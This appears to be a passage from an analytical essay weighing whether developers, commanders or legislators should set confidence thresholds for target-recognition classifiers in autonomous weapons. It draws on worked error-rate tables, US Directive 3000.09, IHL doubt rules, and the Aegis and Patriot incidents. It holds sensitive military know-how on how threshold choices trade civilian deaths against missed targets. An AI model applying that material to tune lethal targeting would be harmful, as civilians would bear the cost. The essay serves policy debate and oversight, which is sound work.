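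Minimum object size is a less visible setting. Suppose a detector ignores anything less than 16 pixels long, and each pixel covers 25 centimetres of ground. A five-metre lorry is 20 pixels long and gets a score. If the drone flies twice as high, the lorry is only 10 pixels long and the detector ignores it, however low the confidence threshold. People are too small to register at either height. If the same software also has to warn that people are standing near a target, it will show a launcher in a crowd as a launcher on its own.

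Developers also choose how many video frames must contain a detection before the software reports a target. Suppose a detector flags real targets in 80 percent of frames and a certain kind of civilian vehicle in 5 percent. If the software required three detections in five frames, and the frames were independent, it would report 94 percent of the targets and about 0.1 percent of the civilian vehicles. But the frames aren't independent, because a water tanker that resembles a fuel truck in one frame will probably resemble it in the next four. The improvement over a single frame is therefore smaller, and only testing on video can show how much smaller.

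Some thresholds are set by developers who did not have weapons in mind. YOLO is a widely used family of open-source object detectors. In ordinary use, the version distributed by the software company Ultralytics discards detections that score below 0.25 by default. If its scores were calibrated, that default would imply that a miss is three times as bad as a false positive. This is reasonable for drawing boxes on holiday photographs, where a false box does little harm. How often military users keep the default is unknown.

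Ultralytics' software uses a much lower threshold, 0.001, when it measures a model's quality, because the usual summary score, mean average precision, needs almost the whole curve of precision against recall. This score is the average precision of each class, averaged over all the classes. Many benchmarks also average over several standards for how closely the predicted box must fit the object. A buyer cannot learn from any version of the score how a detector behaves at the one threshold the buyer will use.

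Two invented detectors show how much it can hide. Detector 1 has a precision of 75 percent at every level of recall. Detector 2 has perfect precision for the easier half of the targets and 50 percent after that. Both have an average precision of 0.75. In a test with 1,000 real targets:

| Share of targets found | False positives, detector 1 | False positives, detector 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 167 | 0 |
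| 90% | 300 | 900 |

For a weapon that attacks without review, detector 2 is far better at the strict setting but three times worse at the loose one. A programme office comparing the detectors by mean average precision would have no basis for choosing between them. Averaging over classes adds to the problem, because excellent results on tanks can offset poor results on the class most often confused with buses.

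This partly supports the design-stage view. A commander who receives a threshold control but knows nothing about the penalty weights, the size limit or the frame rule can't tell what the control does. Whoever chooses the final threshold therefore needs the designers' documentation, but that doesn't mean the designers should also set the threshold.

### Who decides in practice

The people who write the requirements may have the most influence over the threshold. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), makes the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff responsible for assessing military requirements for autonomous weapons, including their "key performance parameters", the figures a programme has to meet. For a system that recognises targets, the natural figures are a minimum probability of detection and a maximum false alarm rate.

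Two such figures can fix the threshold even if the requirement doesn't state it. Suppose the system must find 90 percent of military vehicles and flag at most 0.5 percent of civilian ones. The invented classifier, whose two bell curves lie 2.9 standard deviations apart, can't do both, because finding 90 percent of the military vehicles means flagging about 5 percent of the civilian ones. The contractor needs a separation of nearly 3.9 standard deviations, and a classifier that only just reaches it can meet the requirement at only one threshold.

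A better classifier gives the contractor some freedom in choosing the threshold. At a separation of 4.5, every threshold between about 2.6 and 3.2 satisfies the requirement. At the loosest of these, the system flags 50 of 10,000 civilian vehicles and misses 27 of 1,000 military ones. At the strictest, it flags 6 and misses 100. If the programme office praises high detection rates and only checks that the false alarm limit is met, the contractor has every reason to deliver the loosest threshold, and nobody will have weighed the 44 extra civilian vehicles flagged against the 73 extra military vehicles detected.

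Requirement writers can also choose measures that matter less to operators. Kerns points out that programmers care about detection and false alarm rates, while operators care about precision, which also depends on the base rate, the share of real targets among everything the system examines. With 10 military vehicles instead of 1,000 among the 10,000 civilian ones, setting B would have the same detection and false alarm rates, but only about one in nine flagged vehicles would be military.

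*Managing Inherent Risk* (Braun, Brettin and colleagues, 2026) compares safety engineering for cars with its military counterpart. Under the US military's system safety standard, the procuring authority must accept the risk that remains after the designers have reduced it, so manufacturers have to design something the authority will accept. The paper separates the risk of unintended harm from the risk that an undefended threat poses. In targeting, false positives mainly add to the first risk and misses to the second. Braun and colleagues warn that the second is extremely hard to calculate because it depends on what an enemy will do. A procurement official who weighs the two is therefore comparing a figure from a test report with something close to a guess.

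Public evidence about who sets the threshold is thin. The directive shows who has formal duties. Kerns describes a sponsor who handed over a recognition problem without thresholds or costs, which he called subjective and liable to vary widely between users. But his work is a single master's thesis from 2007 about a tool for comparing algorithms, not a fielded weapon. Engineers who work on car braking and drone tracking publish thresholds that they chose themselves, but their products aren't weapons. *Law, life, death, responsibility, and control* (Hughes, 2020) describes four layers of control over an autonomous weapon: political, procurement, technical and tactical. It assigns decisions about how the weapon should recognise targets and civilians to the technical layer, where developers work. But it is a legal analysis of where control lies and does not survey practice in programme offices.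 A Pentagon spokesperson said that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

The common claim that engineers set the thresholds in real weapons is a plausible inference from how people build software. It is much safer to say that engineers shape the error curve, because nobody can build a classifier without choosing classes, labels and a training method.

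### What the directive and the weapons review demand

Directive 3000.09 requires "rigorous" testing under realistic conditions, to a standard that fits the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, but it gives no error rate. An under secretary oversees research priorities that include establishing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", for which the directive gives no figures. The same official oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that don't use AI. The matching instruction for the AI parts concerns requirements for implementing the department's ethical principles and doesn't mention misidentification.

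The Department of Defense policy comes closest to a rule in its glossary, which defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives" and adds that this does not mean never engaging targets. The policy therefore accepts some false positives for the sake of fewer misses, and leaves whoever approves the weapon to decide how to trade one against the other. Three top officials must approve any autonomous weapon that needs senior review, first before formal development and again before fielding. They must verify, among other things, that the weapon's "target selection and engagement logic" and its concept of use account for risks to non-targets.

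The directive's rules on changes favour the design-stage view. Commanders must use a weapon consistently with its design, testing and certification. Any change after initial operational testing requires appropriate further testing, and a version whose algorithms, targets or environment differ substantially from the approved one needs a new senior review. The directive doesn't specify whether moving a threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 is a substantial difference. It also requires testers to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms on new data, so it doesn't treat an approved weapon as finished.

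Most decision aids don't go through the senior review. Weapons that attack only targets selected by an operator are exempt, provided that no mode of operation is intended to be autonomous, and the directive doesn't cover software that isn't part of a weapon system. The three officials may therefore never review the nomination threshold in a system that proposes targets to people. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing this gap by treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The exemption depends more on intention than on capability. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only by doctrine and policy.

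The directive may soon change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed in early September. Later that month, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still described the process as one review before development and another before fielding.

Separately, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol, but it has conducted its own legal reviews as a matter of policy since 1974. According to Wood and Hamilton, the American review assesses whether a weapon could be used lawfully, a lower bar than whether it will be.

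Article 36 doesn't set an error rate either. Hughes examines several criteria, including specific treaty bans, unnecessary suffering, environmental harm and whether a weapon is indiscriminate by nature. Misidentification bears mainly on the last. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if its users can't direct it at a specific military objective, and no treaty defines that as a percentage. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether a weapon meets that definition at setting A, where 36 percent of the flagged vehicles are civilian. Bo and colleagues recommend that states try to identify technical standards that would make an autonomous weapon indiscriminate by nature, which implies that states had not yet agreed on any in 2022.

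Still, the legal review is some reason to fix the threshold. A lawyer who approves a weapon based on tests at setting C has learned little about how it performs at setting A, where it flags a hundred times as many civilian vehicles. If users can move the threshold, the lawyer has to review the whole range or insist on a limit to how far they can move it.

### Objections

Error rates measured on a test range may not hold in a war zone. Supporters of a fixed setting can reply that a commander who changes the threshold faces the same uncertainty with less data. That reply is fair on the first day of a war but gets weaker with time. Braun and colleagues note that defence projects often take decades to develop, so a design choice may take effect in a very different security situation from the one its designers assumed. They suspect that a society at peace would barely tolerate an accidental missile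 launch that it might put up with under threat. A cap on false alarms that officials wrote in peacetime can therefore turn out to be too strict or too loose.

Retraining raises a further difficulty, because even small changes to the training data can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to interpret. Wood and Hamilton explain that models in the field benefit from retraining on current data from the war, and that testing a version can take longer than building the next one. Suppose that a retrained version of the invented classifier separates the vehicles exactly as well as before but gives every vehicle a raw score half a standard deviation higher. At the old threshold for setting B, it would flag 188 of the 10,000 civilian vehicles instead of 50, although the number on the settings page would be the same.

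Anyone who wants a fixed setting should therefore fix the error rate and recalculate the threshold for each new version. This takes labelled test data from the current theatre and people with time to use it. Wood and Hamilton propose that militaries place legal and operational advisers inside defence firms so that review runs alongside development, which could shorten the delay. But the advisers would add no oversight, and the firms would decide whether to ask for advice, so the proposal would have little effect on a firm that prefers not to ask.

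Another objection is that developers don't answer for a strike. Bo and colleagues find that the law is unsettled here. Developers who build a weapon to attack protected people could face prosecution, but a programmer who carelessly set the threshold is a much harder case. It is unclear when developers or buyers would be taking part in a war crime, and when the commander would be responsible instead. If the threshold is fixed at the factory, the commander can say that the setting came with the weapon, and the developer can say that the commander chose to launch it.

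Defenders of the design stage can partly answer this by having someone other than the developer sign the approval. In Braun and colleagues' account, the procuring authority, identified by office, already accepts the remaining risk, and three senior officials approve the most autonomous American weapons. Hughes thinks existing law is mostly sufficient if each layer of control carries its own responsibility, though he suggests a modest change to cover weapons reviewers. This works in theory, but it would work better in practice if the approval document recorded the operating point, so that officials accepted a particular number of misidentified civilians as well as the weapon itself.

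The strongest objection is that a requirement can itself be an unexamined value choice. A technical-sounding figure such as "at least 90 percent detection" may be a round number that someone copied from the previous contract. Fixing it early makes it consistent and easy to test, but doesn't make it right. Braun and colleagues cite the principle, from an international guide for writers of safety standards, that tolerable risk should reflect "the current values of society", and they admit a gap between those values and criteria that engineers can use. They also observe that the people a defence system puts at risk may not be the people who make the decisions.

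The best reply is that people can at least challenge a written requirement, but not a default that nobody noticed. To challenge the requirement, however, they must be able to read it. Human Rights Watch (2023), together with a Harvard law clinic, urged the United States to make its reviews under the directive transparent and to limit the use of waivers, which the Deputy Secretary of Defense can grant in cases of urgent military need. Braun and colleagues see a reason to withhold some information, since full disclosure could help an attacker. An enemy who knew the exact threshold, frame rule and minimum size could try to stay just below them. Publishing the highest false positive rate that officials will accept would reveal much less, and it is the figure civilians have most reason to ask about.

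## The case for letting commanders set the threshold for each mission

Testers approve a weapon for a range of conditions before a commander uses it in a particular place on a particular day. People who want commanders to set the threshold argue that the right setting depends on facts nobody has until the mission, above all how many civilians are nearby and what will happen if the enemy gets away. They add that commanders already make such decisions, as when an officer who orders artillery fire near a village decides how much risk to accept and who will bear it.

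Commanders also answer for the result. James McPherson, then a senior civilian official of the US Army, told a conference that American commanders "will always retain full responsibility for the weapons they employ", according to Breaking Defense's *The Art of Command, The Science of AI*. At the same event, Air Force general David Kumashiro suggested that commanders could adjust the parameters of their subordinates' AI advisers as part of giving orders. Department of Defense policy requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase loose enough to cover setting the threshold or only choosing when to launch.

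### At sea and in a city

Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, wrote a book on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that uses AI to find objects in drone video and other data. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), she says that people seem to expect a much higher appetite for risk in a sea battle in the Indo-Pacific than on land, and certainly than in a city. Once a war had started and civilian ships had had time to leave, US planners could treat everything inside a marked area of sea as hostile. An algorithm that could detect a ship but not identify it would then be good enough, although planners would still worry about hitting their own vessels. Manson is relaying an argument others made to her and does not describe it as a rule in force.

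Part of this difference needs no change in anyone's appetite for risk. Take the invented classifier again, with its two bell curves 2.9 standard deviations apart, and suppose that it works equally well on ships and lorries. Let k be the number of civilian objects for each military one. The odds that an object with raw score t is military are then e^(2.9t − 4.2) / k. Someone who thinks a false positive r times as bad as a miss should attack only when those odds exceed r, which gives a threshold of

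t = 1.45 + ln(r × k) / 2.9

The table applies this to a box of sea and a city, with r = 9 in both.

| Place | Military objects | Civilian objects | Threshold t | Military objects found | Civilian objects flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box of sea | 50 | 5 | 1.41 | 47 | 0.4 |
| City | 50 | 5,000 | 3.80 | 9 | 0.4 |

Both rows use the same moral view and have the same expected number of civilian objects flagged, but their thresholds are far apart. The sea threshold would flag nearly 400 civilian vehicles if used in the city, and the city threshold would miss about 41 of the 50 warships if used at sea. A single factory threshold would therefore be badly wrong in at least one of the two places.

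The calculation is only as accurate as the count of civilian objects, and a fishing crew without a radio may not know there is a box to leave. The commander or the commander's staff are usually best placed to estimate how many civilians are nearby. But how much worse a false positive is than a miss is a value judgment, and knowing the area well doesn't give anyone special authority to make it. Supporters need a further argument for leaving that judgment to commanders, and they usually take it from the law.

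### Doubt levels that a commander can adjust

Schmitt and Thurnher, who both taught law at the US Naval War College, gave an early and detailed version of the legal argument in *Out of the Loop* (2013), a response to Human Rights Watch's call for a ban on autonomous weapons. They point out that the law already leaves commanders to judge, using common sense and good faith, how much civilian harm is acceptable, and requires those judgments to be reasonable.

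They read the doubt rule in the same way. On their account, doubt rules out an attack only if it would make a reasonable attacker hesitate in the same circumstances, which include the danger to friendly forces, the military value of the target and the likelihood of a later opportunity to attack. The permissible level of doubt therefore varies with the situation.

Schmitt and Thurnher then describe how a machine could follow such a rule. Software would assign values to what its sensors detect, so a child-sized figure would lower the probability that a person is a combatant, and firing a weapon would raise it. Somebody would also set the level of doubt at which the weapon holds fire. If developers fix that level, a commander may use the weapon only where the level is reasonable, which might mean a "hot" battlefield but not a quiet district. With an adjustable weapon, the commander could set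 the level before launch or change it by radio during the mission, for example if intelligence reported displaced civilians in the area. They also imagine weapons that adjust the level automatically according to programmed variables, allowing more doubt about vehicles moving towards friendly forces.

They prefer the adjustable version and write that "ideally" a commander could dial the values up or down. They compare these settings to rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may fire, which are often stricter than the law. A weapon that reached its limit would break off or ask a person for guidance. They expect armed forces to set strict thresholds because no human reviews each attack.

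In their view, the decisive moment comes when the commander orders the weapon into battle, so a commander who can't change the setting is still responsible for judging whether it suits the place. Similarly, according to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, people exercise their accountable role by authorising force before the weapon is deployed.

Responsibility based on a decision made before launch weakens over time. Schmitt and Thurnher concede that the longer a weapon runs after a human last set it, the greater the risk of an attack the commander did not expect, and the less reasonable the decision to use it. Underwater, or where an enemy jams radio links, launch will probably be the last chance to change anything.

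A larger gap in their account is that the standard of reasonableness doesn't specify a probability. A soldier deciding whether to fire doesn't calculate one, so there is no record of reasonable attackers' thresholds that would show whether 0.8 or 0.9 is right. The law as they describe it could condemn a threshold that was far too low after an attack, but it would help a commander little in choosing between two plausible ones.

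### A risk dial for targeting staff

In *Expediting the targeting process responsibly using artificial intelligence* (2022), Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff of the US Army War College designed a decision aid with a knob that sets the commander's risk tolerance. They expect software in a large war to find thousands of possible targets within a short time, far more than analysts can re-check. They considered letting commanders move the classifier's threshold directly but thought this would not be an intuitive way to express acceptable risk. With the knob, a commander can set risk tolerance low for a crowded city and higher when the enemy is about to overrun friendly troops.

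A controller uses the knob setting and the classifier's confidence in each detection to decide how many human checks that detection gets. With maximum involvement, a person verifies the output of every stage. With minimum involvement, software handles everything up to the last step, including the choice of weapon and the estimate of collateral damage. Moderate involvement works like the minimum, except that a person steps in if the confidence or the collateral risk fails a strict test. At every level, a human makes the final decision to fire.

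The controller uses fuzzy logic, which applies rules to values that can belong partly to more than one category. In Lowrance and colleagues' worked example, the commander's tolerance is 33 out of 100, which counts as half "low" and half "moderate", and the software's confidence is 66, which counts as half "moderate" and half "high". One rule applies to each of the four combinations, with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each rule gives a level of involvement, scored 0 for minimum, 0.5 for moderate and 1 for maximum, and the controller averages the scores. An average below 0.25 means minimum involvement and one above 0.75 means maximum. If the rule table is symmetrical, so that the four rules give 0.5, 0, 1 and 0.5, the average is 0.5 and the detection gets moderate checks.

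Fuzzy logic is used here to avoid hard cut-offs, but the limits of 0.25 and 0.75 bring them back. With the same table and the knob at a wholly moderate setting, a detection at 66 gets moderate checks and one at 67 gets the minimum. With the knob at 33, even the most confident detection doesn't get the minimum. The knob therefore moves a threshold, and the designers' choice of categories and rules determines how far. A commander would need to know those choices to predict what a small turn of the knob would do.

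The knob also does not help with objects the classifier never detects. Lowrance and colleagues suggest that analysts spot-check the raw images for these. Beyond the worked example, they reported no simulation or trial of the controller and left experiments for later.

### Aegis as a precedent

Warship crews have been setting engagement criteria in advance for decades. Aegis, the US Navy's main ship defence system, tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire at them. Montgomery (2019), a US Navy commander, explains in the study *Trust in the Machine* that before a deployment, an Aegis crew learns the characteristics of the region's likely threats and writes "doctrine statements", which are if-then rules about a track's speed, course, range, altitude and reply to a radio request for identification. Crews should update the rules when the ship moves to another region. Engineers at Johns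 Hopkins APL, a laboratory that works for the Navy, describe similar identification rules for groups of ships, based on velocity, position relative to borders and airways, and identification replies.

This is close to what supporters of command-level control want, since the people at risk adapt an approved system to local conditions. But the rules differ from a threshold on a learned classifier. Speed is a physical quantity, so 600 knots means the same thing on every ship. An officer who tightens a speed limit can work out which airliners would still fall within it from how airliners fly. A score of 0.7 has no meaning apart from the model and the data it learned from, and an officer can find out which lorries score above it only through tests. Airliners also follow known routes and normally broadcast their identity, unlike lorries.

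Readable rules have not made Aegis easy to control, either. Combat systems operators Montgomery interviewed didn't trust it to fire without approval, partly because they didn't understand how the doctrine statements interact. The Navy therefore keeps a person in the firing sequence and a keyed switch that disables the missile launchers. If crews struggle to predict the combined effect of rules they wrote themselves, they will probably find the effect of a neural network's threshold even harder to predict.

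### Misread settings and missing feedback

Commanders do not always know the situation. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, in what the U.S. Navy lists as a friendly fire incident. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos how the Navy shot down its own jet* (2025) reports that the ship fired at two friendly jets and targeted a third, and that investigators found its captain "had low situational awareness". The investigation also blamed rushed training and failed equipment. Supporters of command-level control can fairly reply that a developer in an office would have known even less about that night, but their case assumes that commanders are well informed, which armed forces have to ensure.

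Operators can also misread what a setting will do. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, examines the US Army's Patriot air defence system. On 2 April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew saw an incoming missile that later proved to be a false track, and the operator switched the battery to "ready". The battery was in auto-fire mode, so this amounted to an order to fire, and a missile shot down an American jet, killing the pilot. The operator either didn't know which mode the battery was in or had forgotten under stress. Patriot crews now train for such situations, and the Army has since corrected the problems. Training can therefore help, though a mode with two positions is much simpler than a threshold on a scale from 0 to 1.

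Some critics think that training commanders misses the point because the problem arises earlier, in design. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group ARI, describes brittleness and opacity as "upstream design problems, not operator problems", and argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. ARI wants certification before the government awards a contract. This is a good argument against relying on threshold changes to make up for a poor classifier, but a system could still be certified for a range of settings, with commanders choosing within it. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph on how US forces should employ lethal autonomous weapons, combines certification with rules on authority, restrictions and accountability, and has people shape the mission's parameters.

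The objection that commanders face pressure for targets is harder to answer. Manson says that US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their 2026 campaign against Iran, and about 6,000 in the first ten days, using Maven as part of the process. Her account gives no thresholds, so it does not show that anyone lowered one, but it does show a pace at which a commander might want to. Suppose headquarters asks for 1,400 targets from the 10,000 civilian and 1,000 military vehicles in the invented example. Setting B flags 680 vehicles. Loosening it to setting A flags 1,400, but 450 of the extra 720 are civilian. A chart that counted every flagged vehicle as a target would show the unit's output roughly doubling.

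Feedback makes this worse because commanders learn about missed targets more often than about mistaken strikes. When a missed rocket launcher fires, the commander hears about it within minutes. A mistaken strike is hard to recognise from the wreckage, and the victims' relatives may have no way of reaching the unit. A conscientious commander who adjusted the threshold after every known error would therefore tend to lower it.

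Supporters can reply that armed forces could collect the missing information. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, notes that people can in principle verify a machine's identification of a vehicle and retrain the model if it was wrong, and he wants command systems to continue this feedback. A modest amount of checking would catch a large change in the error rate. In 30 randomly chosen strikes, investigators would expect to find about 2 wrong identifications at setting B and about 11 at setting A. The strikes would have to be chosen at random, because checking only those that draw complaints would miss most of the errors. Checking would also take people and surveillance time away from finding new targets, and a commander under pressure is unlikely to volunteer them.

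### What a usable control would show

Brigadier General Ross Coffman told the conference that Breaking Defense covered that any information from a machine should come with a "confidence factor". A commander who sees a bare 0.7 still has to guess what it will lead to. A better control would show the expected results of each setting in the area where the system will operate. For a city where the sensors would see 20,000 civilian and 40 military vehicles a day, the invented classifier would give this:

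| Setting | False positive rate | Civilian vehicles wrongly identified per day | Military vehicles found per day | Military vehicles missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 1,000 | 36 | 4 |
| B | 0.5% | 100 | 25 | 15 |
| C | 0.05% | 10 | 14 | 26 |

A commander who read only that setting C has a false positive rate of 0.05 percent might approve it for an autonomous weapon, but would probably decide against it after learning that it is expected to flag 10 civilian vehicles and 14 military ones each day. The Patriot's record in 2003 shows the same problem in combat. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and the batteries had millions of chances to misidentify one, so the error rate per chance was tiny. Yet two of the system's 11 engagements, or 18 percent, brought down friendly aircraft, which Army investigators called unacceptable.

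The display should also show how uncertain its figures are. Even if the system flagged none of 6,000 civilian test vehicles at setting C, the entry should be "up to 10 a day", not zero. The estimate of civilian traffic needs a date and a range, because an evacuation or a market day could change the traffic within hours. If the system is a decision aid, the display should also show whether there are enough reviewers for the chosen setting.

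No armed force appears to have published a test of such a display by late 2026. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) contains the nearest published design, a fictional scenario in which a commander compares options for a ground robot and then delegates the details to it. Each option's risk profile covers time, exposure to the enemy and mechanical failure, but not mistaken identity. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) reports a computer simulation in which, under conditions meant to represent dense civilian presence, trust in the AI collapsed before human oversight could reduce the AI's autonomy. Its proposals for future work include a live risk feed and a collateral damage estimator, which would let commanders try out different policies.

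Tests with officers would show whether seeing expected harm makes them choose stricter settings, and whether they still do so when their own troops are under fire. Until someone runs them, the belief that commanders would use a threshold control well rests mostly on analogy with decisions they already make. Even with the display, a commander would still have to decide whether ten misidentified civilian vehicles a day is too many.

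## The case for a minimum set by law or political authority

Two commanders could read the same forecast of ten misidentified civilian vehicles a day, and one might launch the weapon while the other refused. Supporters of a legal minimum think civilians' protection should not depend on which engineer or officer makes the choice. They want legislators, treaty negotiators or national leaders to set a minimum threshold that commanders could raise but not lower.

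Testers would still have to measure whether a system can meet the minimum. Supporters can also argue that a treaty would give civilians some representation. A city's residents have no influence over the enemy's engineers or officers, but their government can take part in writing a treaty.

### What the law already requires

The law of armed conflict has rules for uncertain targets, but they don't set a percentage. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Sari notes that this duty is also customary law, so it binds countries that never ratified the protocol, such as the United States.

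*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) whose current version dates from March 2026, explains "feasible" as whatever is practicable in the circumstances, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. A commander can therefore meet the duty to verify by doing everything feasible and still be unsure.

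Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52 has a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. That presumption would cover a farm lorry but not a tank.

Neither article specifies how much doubt is enough. If any doubt were enough, the threshold would have to be 1 and nobody could lawfully attack. States don't read the rule that way. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that Article 50 applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after a commander has assessed the information reasonably available, and that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. This lets the danger to those troops affect how much doubt is tolerable, much as giving soldiers' lives double weight lowered the threshold for the lorry from 0.67 to 0.5.

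The best-known court test comes from the trial of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. In 2003, judges at the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a soldier must not attack a person when it is not reasonable to believe, in the circumstances and with the information available, that the person is a combatant. They listed clothing, activity, age and sex among the things a soldier might consider. To convict, they required prosecutors to show that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a combatant. Because the test marks when an attack becomes a crime, a careful army would presumably require considerably more certainty before attacking.

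American military lawyers long resisted the presumption of civilian status. In its 1992 report to Congress on the Gulf War, the Pentagon objected that Article 52 shifts the burden of establishing how a building is used from the defender, who knows, to the attacker, who does not. The Department of Defense's 2015 Law of War Manual denied that customary law contains any such presumption. The department reversed its position in July 2023, and American commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time "indicates" that they are military objectives. Evidence of very different strengths could indicate that, so the change did not tell commanders how much evidence they need to overcome the presumption.

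A legal minimum for the amount of evidence would cover only part of the legal task. Sari divides the duty to verify into four elements: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding what the target is in law, and establishing which person or object is the target. A confidence threshold mainly concerns the second. If software gives a lorry a score of 0.95 as a military truck, somebody still has to decide whether destroying it now would bring a definite military advantage, which is part of the legal definition of a military objective.

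Sari and the ICRC also disagree about when the duty applies, which affects what a legal minimum would have to measure. The ICRC holds that legal judgments must come before a person activates an autonomous weapon and must cover every strike it might make, anywhere in its area and for as long as it is active. Sari argues that the duty concerns the actual person or object under attack, so nobody can fully discharge it until the weapon has found that target. The ICRC's view fits a limit on the mistakes a commander can expect from the whole mission, while Sari's fits a minimum probability for each target at the moment of attack.

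### "Reasonable certainty" and "near certainty"

Armed forces and political leaders have added standards that sound more like thresholds. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American-led land command gave its troops a card with the rules of engagement. Soldiers needed "positive identification" before firing, which the card defined as "a reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military target". This is a positive requirement, whereas the protocol only forbids attacking when in doubt.

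In May 2013, President Barack Obama approved a stricter standard for strikes outside the United States and outside "areas of active hostilities", which in practice meant strikes in places such as Yemen and Somalia. The standard required near certainty both that the intended target was present and that no non-combatants would be hurt. Before that, the government had no published common standard for these strikes.

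Donald Trump replaced Obama's guidance in 2017. *The New York Times* later reported that some plans under the new rules still required near certainty that a strike would not harm women and children, but only reasonable certainty that it would not harm civilian men. Joe Biden restored the stricter standard in 2022, and CBS News reported in February 2025 that Trump had loosened the limits again. Because a later president can undo a minimum set by an earlier one, some supporters of a minimum prefer a treaty.

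These standards describe what decision-makers believe, and sincere beliefs can be wrong. In January 2015 an American strike near the Afghanistan-Pakistan border killed two hostages, the American aid worker Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. The White House said afterwards that officials had been nearly certain no civilians were there. One such case does not show that near certainty was usually misplaced. Finding out would require a count of how often officials were right when they were nearly certain, and the government has not published one.

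### Should the standard be a number?

Supporters of a numerical minimum point out that phrases like these mean different things to different people. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, learned this after a 1951 intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". His colleagues had all agreed to the phrase, but when he asked what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. American intelligence agencies now have a scale on which "nearly certain" means 95 to 99 percent. Nobody has officially applied that scale to the 2013 guidance. If someone did, a 95 percent threshold would imply that a false positive is 19 times as bad as a miss, and a 99 percent threshold would imply that it is 99 times as bad.

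A numerical minimum would also be easier to check. If a law required at least 95 percent of the vehicles a weapon attacks to be military, investigators who examined 60 randomly chosen strikes and found no mistakes could be about 95 percent confident that the weapon was meeting the requirement, by the same rule of thumb that testers use. A 99 percent requirement would take about 300 strikes. No sample of strikes could show whether a unit was meeting a standard of "reasonable certainty", because each investigator would have to decide what the words meant. Likewise, the common argument that machines misidentify fewer civilians than soldiers do can't be tested without figures for both machines and soldiers.

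Another argument applies only to software. A classifier needs a threshold, and if the law does not specify one, the number will come from a contract, a default setting or a commander. The people who make these choices are usually less visible to the public than lawmakers.

Those who oppose a fixed percentage mostly hold that the certainty required depends on the circumstances. Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss argue this in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019), as Schmitt had earlier with Thurnher. On this view, 80 percent might be enough when a launcher is about to fire and far too little when troops could safely wait an hour, so a fixed figure would be wrong in one case or the other.

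Adil Haque, a law professor at Rutgers University, would allow less of this flexibility. In *Killing in the Fog of War* (2012), he argues that killing a civilian is worse than failing to save a soldier, so soldiers must accept some extra risk to themselves before they shoot at somebody who may be a civilian. In the cost formula, this means a cost ratio above 1 even when the lives weighed against the civilian's are those of one's own troops. Schmitt and Schauss are more convincing in arguing that the ideal threshold varies. But a minimum doesn't have to be ideal for every case, and Haque's argument gives a reason to set one that danger to one's own troops cannot lower indefinitely.

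The ICRC has a more basic objection to numbers. It accepts that the doubt rule requires assessing whether there are enough indicators to justify an attack. But it says these assessments are contextual and qualitative and "cannot be reduced to mathematical formulae or numerical values" in a weapon's target profile, the description of what the weapon should look for. Its example is a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The law allows an attack during the theft if the thief is helping the enemy but not if the thief wants to sell the weapons, though the two thefts would look the same on camera.

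That example shows that a classifier's score can leave out the most important fact, but it doesn't show that the fact has no probability. An intelligence officer might well think it 70 percent likely that the thief is working for the enemy. The danger is that people will treat the classifier's score as the whole answer. Suppose a score of 0.95 correctly gives the chance that a lorry is an army model, and one in five lorries of that model now belongs to a civilian haulage firm. The chance that this lorry is in military hands is then 0.95 × 0.8, or 76 percent. An operator who compares 0.95 with a legal minimum of 0.9 would approve the attack, although the correct figure is well below the minimum.

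There is also evidence that a limit can turn into an allowance. Marc Garlasco, who worked on high-value targets at the Pentagon during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told CBS's *60 Minutes* that planners could go ahead with strikes expected to kill up to 29 civilians, but at 30 they needed permission from the defence secretary or the president. A planner whose estimate came to 31 had a good reason to choose a smaller bomb, which is the purpose of such a limit, but also a reason to revise the estimate downward.

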